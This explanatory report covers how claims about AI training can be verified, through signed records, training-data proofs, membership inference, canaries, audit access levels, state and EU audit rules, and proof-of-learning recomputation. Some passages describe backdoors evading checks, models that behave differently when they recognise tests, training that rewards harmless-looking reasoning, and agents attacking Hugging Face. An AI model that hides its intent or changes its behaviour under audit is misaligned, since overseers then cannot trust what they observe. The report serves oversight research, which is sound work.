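3. Sign the statement with a private cryptographic key.

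Anyone who receives the model can compute the fingerprint of their copy, compare it with the one in the statement, and check the signature with the developer's public key. If both checks pass, the holder of the key made this statement about exactly this file, and nobody has altered either since.

A signature does not make a record true. A developer that used 1.1×10^26 FLOP can sign a record that gives the figure as 8×10^25, and the signature will pass every check. The signed record is still useful because the developer cannot change its account later without detection. Cryptographers call a fingerprint a commitment when someone uses it to fix a file's content without revealing the file. A developer that publishes a commitment to its training data before the run cannot pass off a cleaner data set to an inspector a year later. If the record turns out to be false, the signature also shows who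 vouched for it.

Tan and colleagues designed their scheme mainly for companies that download models from others and worry about tampering along the way. They do not expect every model to arrive with a trustworthy record, and propose quarantining a file when the evidence for it is insufficient. A regulator could sensibly adopt the same rule. Tan and colleagues also concede that a subtle backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour set off by a rare trigger, can get past such checks. In Aguirre and Millet's proof of concept, a security chip in the server, rather than the developer, certifies the record. This removes one reason for doubt, but the demonstration covers only fine-tuning.

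### Proving which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gave the problem of checking training data its first formal statement. It defines a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. The verifier must accept an honest record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a record that names different data with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δs are well below one half. The rejection requirement covers any false record a developer could feasibly compute, even one that takes more computation than the original run. Earlier work on a related problem had considered only cheaters who wanted to save computation, but a developer with forbidden data to hide might use a great deal of it.

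In their scheme, the verifier receives the data, the settings with their random seeds, and the checkpoints. Repeating the whole run from this record would be the obvious test, but a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Choi and colleagues therefore look for cheaper tests, and the most interesting one relies on memory. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define

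*memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts at W − loss on d at W*

Held-out texts are texts the developer kept out of training for comparison. A model's measured memory of a text is highest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then fades. A verifier can therefore sample the declared texts and check whether the model's memory of each one jumps at the expected checkpoint.

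Choi and colleagues tried this on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens over 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A 1% sample of the data was enough, and their new tests took about 1.3% as much compute as the training. The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to a billion weights, but weaker near the end of training. A billion weights is tiny by today's standards, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

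The same idea gives an estimate of how much declared data the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold so that only 10% of held-out texts show a smaller jump in memorisation. If the model trained on all the declared texts, few of them should fall below the threshold, say 1%. If the developer skipped half of them, about 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5% would fall below it. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 55%, an upper bound on the skipped share that is close to the true 50%.

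A record can be internally consistent and still be false, so Choi and colleagues also restrict which records are valid. The developer must compute the random seed from fingerprints of all the data, and the seed then determines the starting weights and the order of the texts. Changing one bit of one text would change the order, and the checkpoints would no longer match it.

They present these as practical tests, without a guarantee. The scheme also gives the verifier access to the developer's data, weights and code, which many developers would refuse. The rule about seeds cannot work for reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance, so the scheme leaves out a growing part of what a verifier would want to check.

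### Why "not trained on X" is harder

A developer can support the claim that it trained a model on a certain text by pointing to one place in the training record. Showing that it did not train on the text requires the developer to account for the entire record and convince the verifier that nothing is missing from it.

Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one stretch of a GPT-2 run, in one case 50% more text of the same kind. The memory test, which checks declared texts, did not detect the addition because the verifier had no copy of the extra texts to try. Repeating the affected stretch of training did expose it. But the tests can still miss small additions, and Choi and colleagues say the tests cannot yet detect copyright violations, where the undeclared item may be a single book.

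Even a complete and authentic list of training files would not settle what counts as training on forbidden material. Suppose a rule forbids training on a set of papers about dangerous viruses. A verifier can search the data for the fingerprints of those papers, but this finds only exact copies. It would miss a translation, a student's summary, or a set of questions and answers generated from them by another model. A developer could therefore honestly report that none of the listed papers were in the data, even though the model had learned most of what they contain, which is presumably what the rule was meant to prevent.

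When a developer reports a test score, readers assume that the test questions were not in the training data. This exclusion claim should be fairly easy to support, because the questions are a short, known list. Yet according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that no major developer adequately discloses the overlap between training data and tests.

### What membership inference can prove

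An outsider who has no training record can try to guess from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. This is called membership inference. The usual clue is the loss, which tends to be lower on texts the model was trained on. Authors and publishers would like to use such tests in court.

Researchers once judged these methods by their average accuracy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for counting how many training texts a method catches when its false-positive rate, the share of unused texts it wrongly flags, is 0.1% or lower. Most earlier methods did poorly on this measure. Even 0.1% can be too high. If a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 100, a method that catches 10% of used articles at this rate flags 10 articles correctly and about 10 wrongly, so half of the accusations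 are false. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers an addition to existing methods that keeps this share of false accusations below a chosen limit.

All such figures depend on knowing how the model would treat a text that it never saw. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for a large commercial model, nobody can know this. The false-positive rate for a text *x* is

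*Pr(the test flags x | the developer trained the model without x)*

Estimating the test's false positive rate requires training many copies of the model without *x* and counting how often the test still flags *x*. Researchers do this with small models in the laboratory. An outsider studying a commercial model has only one copy, does not know the rest of its training data, and could not afford to train another.

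The available substitutes all have flaws. A newspaper might compare its old articles with ones it published after the developer stopped collecting data. But the new articles mention new events, so a model may predict the old ones better even if it wasn't trained on them. Articles from just before and just after the cut-off date are more alike, but comparing them tests only a few weeks of publishing, and developers sometimes add data from after the official date.

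Comparing a text with versions that its author never published looks more promising but can still produce false accusations, as Zhang and colleagues show with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was equally likely. A developer then removes every page of the books from its data but keeps Wikipedia. The real text will still be more predictable to the model than the same text with Leo Osborne in it, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books, even though it had removed them as promised. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found a similar weakness. These methods often flag texts that merely resemble a training text, and Rezaei and Liu describe how a company on trial could use such mistakes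 to discredit the auditor.

Zhang and colleagues mean their argument to cover future methods too, because a better test would not supply the missing comparison. The newer work by Zhao and colleagues does not obviously avoid this problem, since limiting false accusations also requires a reference for how the model treats texts it was not trained on. An outsider will struggle to find one that a court should trust.

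Most sound ways to show that a developer trained on a text require preparation. The text's owner can hide a random string, called a canary, in a page before publishing it. If the owner drew the string from *N* equally likely ones, and the model was not trained on it, the chance that it ranks among the *k* most predictable to the model is at most *k/N*. With a million possible strings, the canary would rank in the top 100 by luck at most once in 10,000 times. The owner knows these odds from the random draw, so nobody has to retrain the model to estimate them. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere. A watermark works similarly, by slightly favouring some words over others according to a secret key. Without preparation, an owner can still try to make the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt.

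All of these methods support the claim that a developer did use a text. If they find nothing, the developer may still have used the text but stripped the canary string out, or the model may have been trained on the page only once and not memorised it. A regulator could therefore plant canaries in forbidden material to catch violations, but it could not certify a developer as compliant just because it found none.

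### When the data do not reveal their effect

Even a verifier with the complete data could misjudge what a model learned from them. Cloud and colleagues reported the clearest example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeat the experiment in these steps:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
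2. Throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, until 10,000 examples remain.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, without showing it the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts with 100 answers to each.

In one version, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. An inspector could read all 10,000 lists without finding any mention of one.

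Nief and colleagues then show how fragile the effect is. It depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W₀* alone and trains a small addition to them:

*W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be. The wolf figure peaked at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way, the effect disappeared. Llama 3.1, one of the models they tried, never showed it.

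The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. After the student was trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. An auditor who tested only with the second prompt would have concluded that the model had no tendency to mention wolves.

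This is no reason to think that ordinary pretraining data are full of hidden messages, and Nief and colleagues call the channel unstable. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA explains those results. A verifier therefore needs more than a list of files when other models wrote some of them. The training record should also include which model wrote the data, what instructions it had, and the fine-tuning settings. Even these details would not predict the effect exactly, because the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed for training, so two lists of numbers from the same teacher can affect a student differently.

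### Whether training rewarded the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. This is useful only if the written reasoning reflects the model's intentions reasonably well. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write such reasoning whatever it goes on to do. A developer's statement that it did not reward the written reasoning is therefore a safety claim, and outsiders who see only the finished model cannot check it directly.

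A developer can also make a false claim about training in good faith. It may intend its scoring programs to read only the final answer, but a bug in one of them may let it read the whole transcript. Staff may read the reasoning before choosing examples for later fine-tuning, which favours some kinds of reasoning even if no one calls it a reward. A written policy is weak evidence that such mistakes did not happen. A verifier would need a log of the exact text each scorer received, for every kind of task in training.

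With such logs, a spot check could do a lot. If the mistake affected 1% of training attempts, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

*1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%*

If a mistake affected 0.1% of attempts, the verifier would need to check about 3,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that the logs are authentic and none are missing. It also leaves out indirect effects. Rewarding answers can change the reasoning even when no scorer sees it, because the same weights produce both.

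### Two disputes over users' data

In September 2026, outsiders had good reason to check statements about training but could not. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Anyone can check the proof, because OpenAI also released it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, but the argument has been about where the proof came from.

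Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been pursuing a closely related approach. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, throughout the project. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer, but he also says that he does not know whether it did and is not accusing anyone.

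OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company considered it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. The next day OpenAI went further, saying it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. That statement appears in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

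These statements are compatible, since the later one covers only two months, but each needs different evidence. Logs of who opened which accounts would help show whether staff saw the drafts. Records of the agents' messages and tool use would show what they read while working. OpenAI says it offered to show the two mathematicians all its prompts, which would reveal what people told the agents but not what the model had already learned. To check what it had learned, an investigator would need a dated list of every data set that OpenAI derived from users' sessions. A search for exact copies of the drafts might fail, because removing identifying details changes the text. The investigator would also have to know which checkpoint to examine, because OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and gave the agents a newer version partway through.

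Both sides also cite the mathematics. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly and that, for a simpler set of equations, even the results are different. Buckmaster says almost nobody else was using this approach, which applies a smooth outside force to the fluid. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem, including those that allow a force. To judge how much any of this proves, one would have to know what the same model would have found without the pair's data. Zhang and colleagues say this comparison is missing in membership inference. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the approach earlier, so a model might also have learned it from their work.

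The other dispute concerns biology. Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found a new enzyme system after one of them noticed repeated stretches of DNA, a pattern similar to the gene-editing system CRISPR. Nobody yet knew what the system does, Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher associated with the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had been sharing with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic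 suggested, Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

Anthropic's statement about access is easier to check than its statement about training, because it concerns one team and one system of permissions, and an auditor could inspect the settings and logs. The statement about training rules something out at every stage of a model's history. Mestre's own suggestion raises a separate question, which depends on the instructions staff gave the agents during the search.

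Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. The investigators would have to work in confidence, because such records contain other customers' conversations. They would also need the unpublished drafts, because they couldn't search a data set for text they hadn't seen.

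## What outside auditors can see today

How much such an investigation could settle would depend on what the company let the investigators see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted auditors' access into categories that several later papers use. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as some activations or the probability it gave each possible next token. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its weights and gradients, and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

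Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access rather than a step beyond it, because an auditor who has the weights still has no list of the training files. It is the most important category for claims about training but also the most loosely defined, covering anything from a two-page model card to complete logs. The table therefore separates documents the developer wrote for readers from records of the run itself.

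| What the auditor sees | Claims about training the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | That a text went in, if its owner planted a canary or the model recites a long passage |
| Documents | Whether the declared figures agree with one another, taking the developer's word for each |
| Partial internals | As for outputs, with better measurements, plus a rough check on the model's size |
| Full weights, data and logs | The declared run's compute, data, method and checkpoints; that data stayed out, if the records are complete |

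Token probabilities let an auditor measure a model's loss on a chosen text, although a low loss does not prove that the developer trained on it. They can also reveal parts of the model's architecture, such as the width of its layers. An auditor could use these details to check the declared number of weights, but would still have no independent figure for the number of training tokens, which is also part of the compute formula.

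None of these levels is enough to test the claim "we ran no other training of that size", since they all concern the declared model.

Authors also define these labels differently. Seth and Sankarapu include training data and the training process in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues do not. A contract that promises an auditor "white-box access" should therefore specify whether this includes training records.

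Some researchers put more weight on outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and works regardless of the system's internals. That seems right, but the paper also says the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is hard to accept for models that recognise tests. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models also adapt to whoever they think is asking, giving more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees, though the effects were small on average (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026).

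### What evaluators get in practice

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examined public reports from AI companies and outside evaluators. Evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and they had days rather than weeks. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually have no time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

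Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model. No leading company appeared to have told evaluators more than the basics about its training data, such as which topics it had excluded. Sometimes a company gave evaluators an assurance instead of evidence. OpenAI, for example, attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Companies have shared more about their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government evaluators details of how their safety filters work and where they are known to be weak.

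The paper proposes three access levels, each combining model access, information and time. The first offers black-box access and minimal information, and the second grey-box access and substantial information. The third adds white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. It excludes training logs and records of chip use, because Charnock and colleagues designed it for finding dangerous capabilities. An auditor with this access could learn a great deal about what the model can do, but would lack the records to check that its training took 8×10^25 FLOP.

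The survey dates from January 2026 and covers only public information, so it may understate what evaluators see now. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving embedded evaluators access comparable to what the company's own risk teams have.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusion. The levels differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The cost figures are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume significant investment soon after the paper appeared in January 2026.

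| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, written reasoning, a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Available already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial internals, samples of training logs and data, compute allocation records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
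| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and hardware tests | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. The audit can miss abilities that need skilful elicitation, and any difference between what the documents describe and what staff do.

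At AAL-2, the auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

Neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 would reveal an undisclosed training run. The compute allocation records available at AAL-2 don't solve this, because the company supplies them. Suppose a company lists 200 training runs and an auditor picks 20 at random to examine. The auditor has a one in ten chance of examining any particular run on the list, but would miss a run that the company left off it even after examining all 200.

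An audit can miss a company's riskiest system even if the company doesn't lie. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of judging a company by its most visible product. Developers also keep internal research models, versions for particular customers, and tools with wider permissions than anything they sell. An auditor can correctly conclude that the public chatbot is well controlled without knowing anything about a more capable model that only staff use.

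AAL-3 auditors should detect major undisclosed runs if they can account for the company's computing power. They still assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. According to Brundage and colleagues, someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for such cases, for example an agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would look for deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs, though they could still miss a completely new method of evasion.

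An AAL-2 audit could therefore make the compute and data figures in the developer's statement about its 8×10^25 FLOP model much more credible. Checking the claim that there was no other run of that size requires at least an AAL-3 audit.

Only the estimated date for AAL-2 has passed, and the field seems to have missed it. Brundage and colleagues said that date depended on standard methods and on ways to protect companies' intellectual property. In September 2026, Krywko reported that no standard defined a rigorous audit. Intellectual property protection was also at an early stage when Brundage and colleagues wrote. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried a system for confidential testing in secure hardware, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

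Parts of AAL-2 exist, since METR used confidential material for its October assessment of Anthropic. But METR based its judgement of Claude Mythos 5.2 on access closer to AAL-1. With AAL-2 still unsettled in December 2026, an early 2027 date for AAL-3 looks optimistic.

### The audit gap

Many governments have already written rules that assume better access than auditors have. Seth and Sankarapu, who introduced the idea of fragile assurance, call this mismatch the audit gap. They examined 21 governance instruments, of which 17 are national or international laws, standards and guidelines. The other four are for comparison, and include a vetoed California bill and AI companies' own safety frameworks. They coded each instrument in five steps:

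1. Record what the instrument asks developers to document or test.
2. Infer which properties of the model someone would have to establish for that to be meaningful.
3. Record what kind of evidence the instrument accepts.
4. Assign the level of access that this evidence assumes.
5. Compare it with the highest level that four leading evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, routinely had in 2024 and 2025.

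Green means that evaluators already have the access they need, amber means that special arrangements could provide it, and red means that nobody yet uses such access at scale. No instrument in the full inventory is entirely green. Three are red, 16 are amber, Singapore's AI Verify is part green and part amber, and a non-binding United Nations resolution has no colour. AI Verify did best because it tests measurable properties, such as robustness to specified inputs, and does not test whether a model is free of hidden objectives.

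Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly a judgement. Reading what a law demands is mostly description, but they also had to decide what an evaluator should be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and used secondary sources for the rest. When they recoded the five most debatable amber rows, the overall result held.

The individual colour ratings are less reliable than the overall result. California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act have the same access code, behavioural tests plus documents, but SB 53 is rated red and Article 55 amber. The paper also states that SB 53 has no civil penalties, although SB 53 was one of the four instruments checked against the primary text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of state laws, lists penalties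 of up to $1 million. These problems do not undermine the main finding that governments ask for assurance about catastrophic risk while most evaluators see outputs and documents.

### What the rules give auditors

Most current rules rely on developers to assess themselves and disclose the results. Illinois is the exception among American states because it adds independent verification (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

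| Rule | Date | Outside audit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Documents |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Not required | Documents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Required every year | Materials "reasonably necessary"; training records not named |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Voluntary | No right of access |
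| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission powers since August 2026 | By the Commission, or by evaluators under the Code | The model, documents and, where appropriate, training data |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary | Not specified in the list of commitments |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins point out that this is not a requirement to be audited. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify it. Neither law gives a private auditor a right to training records.

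In Illinois, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. The auditor does not have to certify that any model is safe. Developers must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they have published. They may require the auditor to read these on company premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, which would make comparing a long training log with other records slow.

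Whether "reasonably necessary" covers training records may depend on what a developer has promised. Under the law, a developer must comply with its own published framework. If the framework commits it to removing dangerous biological material from its training data, an auditor has a good argument for seeing the data and the filtering logs. In the section that the audit covers, an engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor another reason to ask for the records behind a safety claim. But the law also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since an auditor has less to check when a company has promised little.

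California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The law requires a state agency to set criteria by the start of 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but it does not require any developer to hire one, or to show one anything if it does (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier version would have had courts presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it, so developers have less reason to volunteer for one. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from offering audits (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, 2026).

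European rules come closest to mentioning training records. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents, further information and access to a model, including its source code. Auditors that a company hires do not have these powers. For outside evaluators, the Code of Practice matters more. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring signatories to give evaluation teams training data where this is appropriate to the risk and the method, but the Code leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

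The White House accord is the most immediate of these measures but also the vaguest. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor who starts on 31 December may have no agreed standards to audit against for the first month.

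### Who pays the auditor

Outside auditors often depend on the companies they examine for money or equipment as well as access. For example, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, an amount within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

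This does not show that METR's conclusion was wrong. Few nonprofits could easily spend $400,000 on one inquiry, and refusing the credits might have meant examining less evidence. But an investigator who will need a company's help again has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The choice of model is also a concern, because a model related to the one under investigation might miss the same things or describe its behaviour too favourably. An investigator could test for this by giving a sample of the evidence to a competitor's model and comparing the results.

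The new state laws would probably allow such an arrangement. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and California's criteria deal with conflicts of interest, but both states let the company pay as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues would require more at higher assurance levels. AAL-2 auditors would need several sources of income and would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

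Friendship with a company's staff can also compromise an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors who share an office and go for drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Yet he also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless to someone who cannot ask what they mean. Rotating the auditors, or having a second team outside the company review their conclusions, might limit the effect of these friendships while still letting auditors talk to staff.

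Auditors also need to be free to publish. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Some redaction is justified, since a public report should not reveal how to get around a safety filter, so Chiodo goes too far in thinking that any such right to redact defeats the purpose. A better safeguard than banning redaction would be to let someone outside the company, such as a regulator, read the unredacted version. Illinois requires developers to keep an unredacted copy, but they only have to send the state a redacted one.

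### The case against deep access

Companies have good reasons not to show auditors everything. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack, and notes on how to defeat a safety filter would help criminals. Thieves who stole the weights could run the model without any of the company's protections. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several competing companies could accidentally carry what they learn from one to another.

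Technical measures can address much of the security problem. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the company's servers but cannot copy the model's weights. They say auditors can still use every other technique that full white-box access allows, including fine-tuning and studying activations. Companies can also require auditors to work on site, give them accounts that expire, and split sensitive material among several people. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and hackers can also target the auditor's own computers.

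The price of an audit is a weaker objection, since a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the strictest duties in all three states, would spend about 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit. Staff time and delayed releases are bigger problems. Employees have to answer the auditors' questions, and a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe the version the company releases. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

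Trade secrets are harder to protect than model weights, especially in an audit of training. Preventing an auditor from copying the weights protects them well, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. But a useful training method may fit into a sentence, which an auditor will remember after reading it. Confidentiality agreements and bans on working for competitors help, but they also shrink the small pool of people able to do the audit. A developer could reasonably give an auditor wide access to a finished model and still refuse to open its training logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already can. If the company's reasons are good, the auditor should not draw that inference, but still has no evidence for the company's claim.

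## Checking a declared run by repeating parts of it

Because training is a computation, an auditor who has a checkpoint, the data that came next and the training settings can repeat that part of the run and check whether it produces the next checkpoint. This is called recomputation. It covers only the run the developer declared, but one repeat tests the developer's claims about the data, the method and the number of steps together, because a change to any of them would normally have led to different weights.

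### Proof-of-learning

The best-known scheme, proof-of-learning, comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They designed it partly for disputes over stolen models, on the reasoning that only the company that trained a model would have its intermediate checkpoints. A regulator could use much the same procedure:

1. The developer draws random starting weights from a declared distribution, or starts from an earlier model that has its own record.
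2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *n* steps. It also records which data went into each batch, fingerprints of those data, and the settings for each step.
3. The developer signs the record and hands it over. It can hold back the data until the verifier asks for them, because the fingerprints already fix their content.
4. The verifier runs a statistical test to see whether the starting weights look random.
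5. The verifier picks a segment, meaning the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first checkpoint and repeats the *n* steps.
6. The verifier compares its own weights *W′* with the declared weights *W*, and accepts the segment if *distance(W′, W) ≤ δ*, where δ is a tolerance chosen in advance.

The test of the starting weights stops a developer from presenting a partly trained model as untrained, which would leave some computation out of the total. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the test detected training after only about seven steps, when the model's accuracy was barely better than guessing.

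Because of the tolerance, a pass shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible, not that the recorded step produced exactly those weights, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out.

### How many segments to repeat

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats a sample. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier picks *k* segments at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

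*P = 1 − (1 − f)^k*

since each pick misses with probability 1 − *f*, and the verifier is fooled only if all *k* picks miss.

| Share of segments that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks catch it about 3% of the time.

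Suppose the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints during the declared run of 8×10^25 FLOP. Repeating 300 segments would take 3% of the original computation, or about ten weeks on 1,000 chips of the same kind. At six terabytes each, the checkpoints would fill 60,000 terabytes. Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce storage, but each segment would be longer and take more computation to repeat. If only one of the 10,000 segments were false, the verifier would have to repeat 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

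Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared this formula with experiments in *SciCheck*, which describes a system for scientists who want to verify each other's models. They trained three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and produced some records that included training that had never happened. The verifier then repeated ten segments from each record.

| Share of training that never happened | Predicted to pass | Measured |
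|---|---|---|
| 10% | At most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | At most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | At most 0.1% | 0% |

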